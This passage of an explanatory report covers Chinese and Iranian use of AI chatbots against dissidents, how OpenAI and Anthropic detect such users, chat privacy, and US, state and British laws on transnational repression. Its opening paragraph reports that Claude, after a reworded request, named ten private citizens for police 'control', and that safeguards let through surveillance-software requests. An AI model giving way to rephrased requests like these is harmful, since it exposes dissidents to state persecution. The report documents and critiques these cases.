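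The clearest link between AI and one of the February tactics comes from Iran, where a security unit used Claude to build a bot for mass reporting on Telegram. Claude refused some of the Iranians' openly political requests, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software. In one of the Chinese police cases, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on people the authorities considered troublesome, but after the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". In another case it complied over many sessions.

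### How the companies notice

OpenAI does not explain what drew its attention to the February user, but other cases suggest how companies find such users. In the "Peer Review" case, the accounts wrote in Chinese, were active during mainland Chinese office hours and sent prompts in a pattern that suggested people typing by hand. Anthropic's investigators found two operations sharing an exit point on a commercial VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from. One of the people building files on religious leaders told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Companies also tip each other off, as when OpenAI led Anthropic to a network of fake political posts in Kenya.

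Many of these clues are weak on their own. A dissident in Shanghai would also write in Chinese, be awake at the same hours as the police, and use a VPN, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Users' requests are a better guide to who they are than their apparent location.

Three researchers associated with Citizen Lab similarly recommend that companies look for a combination of activities instead of obvious keywords (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, 2026). The activities are monitoring social media, locating people, profiling their weaknesses and inferring their politics, according to a summary by the anoni.net community, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). A journalist might do one or two of these, but few honest users would do all four to the same person.

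Even with good detection, AI companies can describe only the Chinese officials who used their services. Those who kept to local models may be more careful and more numerous. OpenAI calls its evidence "a limited snapshot" in *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), which describes users who sought help with proposals for monitoring critics and Uyghur travellers.

### Who gets told

Anthropic shares identifying details with other companies and with authorities where it considers that appropriate. In February, OpenAI published the names of several targets, the hashtag and some of the evidence. In its account of the China case, OpenAI does not mention informing the police, the county court or the platform that received the forged documents, though it may have done so privately.

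Neither company reports warning the targets in these cases. Hui Bo or Jie could read about themselves in the news. But OpenAI did not name the dissident who met the fake immigration officials, and that person may still believe that the American government made the threat. OpenAI may be unable to warn the dissident, since the user may never have typed the name.

Google and Apple already notify customers whom state-backed hackers have attacked. However, a dissident whom someone discusses with ChatGPT may never have used it, and OpenAI may have no address for them. Pundyk and colleagues therefore want AI companies to warn whole communities, in languages and formats those communities can use. Anoni.net had found no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI by 8 November 2026.

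If the user invented an operation, warning its supposed target would also do harm, because it would frighten that person and so help the operators. A general notice to Chinese exiles that people may be posing as immigration officials carries less of that risk if it describes the report as unconfirmed and explains how to check. It would also reach people the user never mentioned. A private warning is better when investigators have a name and some evidence beyond the user's word, as they did with Hui.

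### The privacy of the chats

A company can expose a police officer this way only if someone can read private chats, and dissidents use chatbots too. An exile might ask ChatGPT to translate a letter from a source in China or improve an asylum statement. A dishonest employee, a hacker or a government with a legal demand could identify that source through the same access that exposed the February user.

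The companies reply that they prohibit this kind of misuse and have to look for it. Under its privacy policy, OpenAI may use people's content to prevent misuse and may share it with authorities. Anthropic argues that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use, partly so that other companies and governments can recognise it. It has also described Clio, a tool that groups and summarises conversations with private details removed, so that staff can study patterns without reading each chat.

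These are good reasons to investigate suspicious accounts, but they do not show that the companies investigate only those accounts. The February report does not include the number of innocent users whose chats investigators opened. Publishing it would let outsiders judge the loss of privacy from the searches as well as the results.

How long companies should keep the chats is harder to decide. Pundyk and colleagues want them to preserve evidence of repression, and the user's prompts may be the only record outside China of the two American episodes. But the longer a company stores everyone's conversations, the more a thief or someone with a forged police demand could obtain. Companies could reduce this conflict by deleting ordinary chats quickly and keeping, under restricted access, those from accounts banned for targeting dissidents.

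## What the law can reach

After an AI company closes an account, only a government can arrest the person who used it. The United States has no federal crime called transnational repression. The term covers many kinds of conduct, and prosecutors have to charge each case under older laws on threats, stalking, false personation or foreign agents. Some of the conduct is legal. In an FBI podcast episode on transnational repression, the narrator says it "sometimes" violates federal law, while Roman Rozhavsky, who leads the bureau's counterintelligence division, says the cases are "usually" violations.

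### What the definitions cover

Emily Morales, a deputy assistant director of the FBI, defines transnational repression on the podcast as a foreign government's attempt to "threaten, silence, coerce or even harm" dissidents, outspoken members of a diaspora or minorities outside its borders. All four of the user's tactics fit this definition, since each could help silence someone. The definition is useful for deciding which tips deserve attention, but it is too broad for a criminal trial because it could also cover an ambassador who writes an angry letter to a newspaper to silence a critic.

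The *Transnational Repression Policy Act* (2025), a pending U.S. Senate bill, has a similarly broad definition and would create no new crime. It would require a national strategy, a guide for targets and training for officials, including immigration officers. Officials drafting the strategy would have to consider making it a crime to gather information about exiles for a foreign government that wants to harass them. They would also have to consider whether wider powers might harm the communities they are meant to protect. This is a real danger because many exiles have innocent reasons to stay in touch with officials at home, such as renewing a passport.

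In its *Letter to Congress on Transnational Repression* (2026), the Committee to Protect Journalists asks Congress to advance this bill. The committee argues that without a common definition, agencies duplicate work and have more trouble training staff and reporting cases. A definition could also help a local police officer see that a broken window and a strange phone call belong to the same campaign, but it would not give the officer a new crime to charge.

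### The charges prosecutors use

The federal law on interstate threats covers messages that cross a state or national border and threaten to kidnap or injure someone, including death threats. It does not cover a warning about breaking the law, so the fake immigration officials would probably escape this charge, but not a charge of false personation.

The federal stalking law also covers harassment across borders. It requires at least two acts, an intent such as harassing or intimidating the victim, and either fear of serious injury or substantial emotional distress. The law therefore suits long campaigns better than a single warning. In the Zoom case, much of the alleged harassment consisted of false complaints, and prosecutors charged a conspiracy to break this law, so they evidently think mass reporting can qualify. No court has tested that view, because none of the defendants has stood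 trial.

Anyone who acts in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control must notify the attorney general, with exceptions for diplomats and some others. Failing to do so can bring up to ten years in prison, even if the person stole no secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026), a grand jury indicted a Chinese citizen on this charge on 1 December. But the law is aimed at helpers on American soil, not officers in China. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit such criminal cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which may exclude much of the harassment of dissidents.

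Prosecutors also must prove whom the helper was working for. *Confronting Transnational Repression* (Cunningham, 2025), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes a Massachusetts man accused of spying on Hong Kong democracy activists and passing their details to Chinese officials. A jury acquitted him in February 2025. Cunningham writes that the jurors did not doubt what he had done but were not convinced that he had knowingly acted for Chinese officials.

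Cunningham complains more broadly that Chinese agents have learned to stop just short of conduct likely to be prosecuted. A group can frighten someone by following them down the street or conspicuously taking photographs, without clearly committing a crime. He wants Congress to make transnational repression a crime in its own right.

### Longer sentences and new state crimes

The U.S. Senate's *Stop TNR Act of 2026* (2026) is a more modest bill, still pending. It would let judges add up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine when someone convicted of a federal crime had knowingly committed transnational repression as part of it. A fake immigration officer's maximum sentence for false personation would rise from three years to 13. The bill would protect anyone physically present in the United States, regardless of immigration status.

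The bill would not close Cunningham's gap, because conduct that is legal today would stay legal. It also fits the forged court papers poorly, because its definition mainly covers efforts to harass, coerce or threaten someone, while a forged order deceives a platform, perhaps without the critic ever learning of it. Even if a judge counted that as harassment, the longer sentence applies only to federal crimes, and forging a county court's papers is mainly a state crime.

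States have moved faster. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1349*, in force since September 2025, created a separate offence of transnational repression. It applies when a foreign government's agent commits one of six listed crimes to discourage protected speech, or for a few similar purposes. The list includes assault, harassment and stalking, but not forgery or impersonating an official.

Texas's harassment law covers one of the user's tactics, because it forbids alarming someone with a report of another person's death that the sender knows is false. A Chinese agent who did this to silence a dissident could therefore be guilty of transnational repression in Texas. That offence doesn't cover the rumours of Jie Lijian's death, which spread two years before it existed.

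Texas also made it a crime for a foreign government's agent to stop someone in the state from breaking that government's laws, or to monitor someone for that purpose, without official approval. This could have applied to the immigration episode if it had happened in Texas. Although the operators invoked American law, they may have been enforcing Chinese law if their purpose was to impose China's limits on speech. The offence carries two to 20 years in prison.

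The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2374* (2025) instead raises the punishment for stalking, harassment, assault and threats. The agent must coerce, restrict or retaliate against someone, while in Texas the intent to discourage speech is enough. Arizona also forbids unapproved criminal investigations for foreign police or prosecutors, but delivering a false warning may not count as an investigation. The same law requires police training to include information about foreign misinformation but also forbids any training on misinformation.

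Tennessee's 2026 law raises criminal offences by one class when the offender acts for a foreign adversary or terrorist group that is trying to intimidate people or suppress their rights, according to the Tennessee House Republicans (2026). If the increase applies to forgery, the law would cover the forged court papers better than the Texas or Arizona laws do. Louisiana's law, which took effect in May 2026, authorises police training on transnational repression by July 2027, according to the Louisiana Legislature (2026).

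| Tactic | Existing federal charge | Extra sentence under the Stop TNR Act | Texas offence of transnational repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as immigration officials | False personation | Yes | Unlikely for a single warning |
| Forging county court papers | None that fits well | Only alongside a federal conviction | No |
| Mass reporting | Harassment, as in the Zoom case | Yes, after a conviction | Only if it amounts to harassment or stalking |
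| False death notice | Harassment, if part of a campaign | Yes, after a conviction | Yes, if meant to harass and silence |

All these laws require proof that the person was working for a foreign government or in its interests, and the only public evidence in the two American episodes is the user's account.

### The British approach

Britain's National Security Act 2023 deals more directly with deception. It makes foreign interference a crime, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A person can commit it by misrepresenting their identity on behalf of a foreign power to interfere with someone's right to free expression in the UK. Operators who posed as British immigration officers to silence a dissident in London would fit that description closely. The act also covers other false statements, so it could apply to a forged court order or a false complaint to a platform.

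British prosecutors also have less to prove about what a helper knew. They need only show that the person ought reasonably to have known the work was for a foreign power. The Massachusetts jury might have reached a different verdict under that rule. The American bill would instead require proof that a proxy actually knew of the foreign government's role. That would protect a private detective whose client lied to him, but it would also protect one who deliberately avoided asking.

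Cunningham thinks no country's law is sufficient yet. Britain's law is broader, but it does not make an officer in China any easier to arrest.

### The 912 Special Project Working Group

The 2023 complaint against 34 MPS officers is the most detailed American account of how Chinese police harass critics online. According to the Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged to a Beijing task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group. They allegedly created thousands of fake personas on Twitter and other sites, some posing as Americans. MPS headquarters chose the topics for their posts, including human rights in Xinjiang, the murder of George Floyd, and the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

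Investigators obtained the group's guide for new members on creating and maintaining fake accounts. It advised them to interact with other users so that the group would not appear to be flooding a platform. The group tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several personas undetected. If the ChatGPT user's office had a similar scheme, its staff had a reason to hide the accounts they lost, but nobody outside the office knows whether it did.

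The most serious allegation concerns a well-known critic whom prosecutors call Victim-1. Under a standing order from headquarters, officers used the group's accounts to make death threats and to demand that US authorities arrest the victim. Like the fake immigration officials, they tried to use US authority against a dissident, but they appealed to real authorities instead of impersonating them. In another incident, officers drowned out an online meeting about countering communism with loud music, screams and threats.

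Schmitz (2023), in *Justice Department Charges 40 Chinese Agents in Transnational Repression Scheme*, lists the two charges as conspiracy to send interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment. Schmitz also describes the officers as operating inside the United States, but prosecutors believed that all 34 lived in China. The officers remained at large.

### Charges without arrests

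Such charges are arguably futile. China does not send its police officers to American courts, and an officer who never leaves China may lose nothing by being charged. The charges also did not end this kind of work. By the user's account, hundreds of operators in one province were doing much the same thing in 2025. Each complaint also takes time that agents and prosecutors could have spent pursuing someone they could arrest.

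But a complaint also makes evidence public, which is useful whether or not anyone goes to prison. OpenAI drew on this complaint in February 2026 when it compared the user's claims with earlier Chinese operations. A dissident who receives threats from dozens of strangers can learn from it that the threats may come from a few officers with many accounts.

Charges can also make travel risky. In April 2025 Serbian police arrested two men, one from China and one from Britain, at the request of the United States. Cunningham reports that they were accused of arranging to have a Los Angeles man harassed to keep him from protesting during Xi Jinping's 2023 visit to San Francisco, and of planning to destroy two statues he had made mocking Xi and his wife. The people they hired were an undercover FBI agent and an informant, and the agent warned the victim. The two men faced up to five years in prison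 on each count of stalking or conspiracy to stalk, and US authorities planned to seek their extradition.

The Serbian arrests are good evidence that charges can catch middlemen who travel, but weaker evidence that they can catch salaried police officers, who have less need to go abroad. In the case of the 912 group, the complaint is probably useful mainly for the information it contains, and it becomes less useful if the government stops warning the people who could use that information.

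### Sanctions and visa bans

The government can also freeze a foreign official's assets or refuse a visa without an arrest or a trial. In March 2025 it imposed financial sanctions on officials who had used Hong Kong's national security laws to "intimidate, silence, and harass" 19 activists abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service. The State Department's "Khashoggi Ban", named after the journalist whom Saudi officials killed in 2018, allows visa restrictions on people who harass dissidents for a foreign government. By December 2024 the department had taken steps to restrict visas for over 100 people, including some from China and Hong Kong.

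These penalties hurt officials who want to travel, bank in dollars or send their children to American universities. A junior officer in a provincial police station may want none of these things. The US government also has to know whom to punish, and OpenAI has not publicly named the user or any of the operators.

Another law bars arms sales to a country if the president finds that it has consistently intimidated or harassed people in the United States. No president has invoked the law since Congress passed it in 1981. Invoking it would add little pressure on China, because the United States has generally not sold arms there since 1989.

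### Who answers the phone

A target can report a case to the FBI by phone or through its online tip form. The FBI sends the tip to a field office and to its Transnational Repression Cell, checks whether the conduct broke federal law, and often contacts the person for more detail. The Justice Department's *Resources* page links to an FBI threat guide, which is available in English and over 60 other languages.

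The FBI needs agents to investigate those tips, and it was short of them before the recent cuts. In 2021 its director said it was opening a China-related counterintelligence case every ten hours, or nearly 900 a year. Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, attributes the cuts to the administration's focus on violent crime and immigration. According to The Bulwark, data obtained by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, showed that the bureau had reassigned nearly a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement. The FBI has said it assigns staff based on its assessment of threats. Dissidents who fear deportation may also be less willing to call the FBI now that its agents do immigration work.

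The FBI also works with the MPS, the Chinese ministry whose officers it helped to charge. In a Reuters interview carried by the Jerusalem Post, FBI director Kash Patel said that MPS officers visit every month and that his staff make return visits. The two agencies cooperate on fugitives, cyber fraud, drugs and violent crimes against children. Patel acknowledged that China remains an adversary on many matters but argued that the risks of cooperation are manageable and the results worthwhile.

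Cooperation on fraud could help many victims, including Chinese ones, but cooperation on fugitives is riskier because Beijing's campaign to bring home suspected criminals has also targeted dissidents. On the FBI's podcast, Morales warns that foreign governments sometimes use false leads and requests for information to get American police to help them unknowingly.

The government has also closed one of its channels to social media companies. The FBI set up its Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017, after Russia interfered in the 2016 election, and used it partly to warn platforms about covert foreign accounts. Daily Excelsior's *Under Patel, FBI heightens focus on violent crime, illegal immigration* reported in June 2025 that the Justice Department had disbanded the task force. Bondi had ordered the closure that February, saying it would free resources for more pressing work and prevent abuses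 of power.

The task force does not appear to have a direct successor. The Transnational Repression Cell still receives victims' reports, but that is different from telling platforms which accounts a foreign police force controls. Individual field offices can still pass on warnings. DiMolfetta (October 2026) reported in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* that states and companies were getting less federal help against foreign influence before the midterm elections. The loss probably matters more for fake accounts and mass reporting than for threats made in person, which a field office can investigate without a platform's help.

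The US government's attention to transnational repression has also become less consistent. The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment discussed it in 2024 but not in 2025 or 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration reportedly ended some foreign aid projects on the subject in 2025, but in July 2026 the State Department began asking for proposals to research it.

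### Congress after the February report

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party responded to OpenAI's findings in a post on X. Its members announced a review and pledged to keep investigating threats to dissidents and American institutions, NTD reported. The committee does not seem to have published any results. Its longer statement, *Moolenaar* (2026), dates from June and concerns OpenAI's next report, on Chinese messages about tariffs and data centres.

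The Congressional-Executive Commission on China published a report on 4 June covering cases of Chinese repression abroad from 2025, according to Fang (2026) in *China Uses Fear and Coercion for Transnational Repression, Congressional Report Says*.

Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the Stop TNR Act on 14 July. Martina (2026) reported for Reuters that Senate staff cited China's new ethnic unity law as a direct factor. The law took effect on 1 July, and Beijing says it gives China the right to pursue certain critics abroad. *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Seek to Curb Rising Cases of Transnational Repression* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) also cites the law, along with Iranian plots to kidnap and kill journalists. The bill may therefore not be a response to OpenAI, despite its timing.

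The bill would require a government strategy against repression carried out with AI, including outreach to technology companies, and a public education campaign. Those provisions would do little about a fake immigration officer or a court order forged without AI. The bill's annual public report on repression in the United States might be more useful, because it would have to describe every kind of method.

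The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Stop Transnational Repression Act of 2026 (S.4967)* lists the bill as pending in the Senate. An older House bill, described in LegiScan's *Countering Transnational Repression Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a working group on transnational repression in the Department of Homeland Security. A committee approved the bill by voice vote in April 2025. Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
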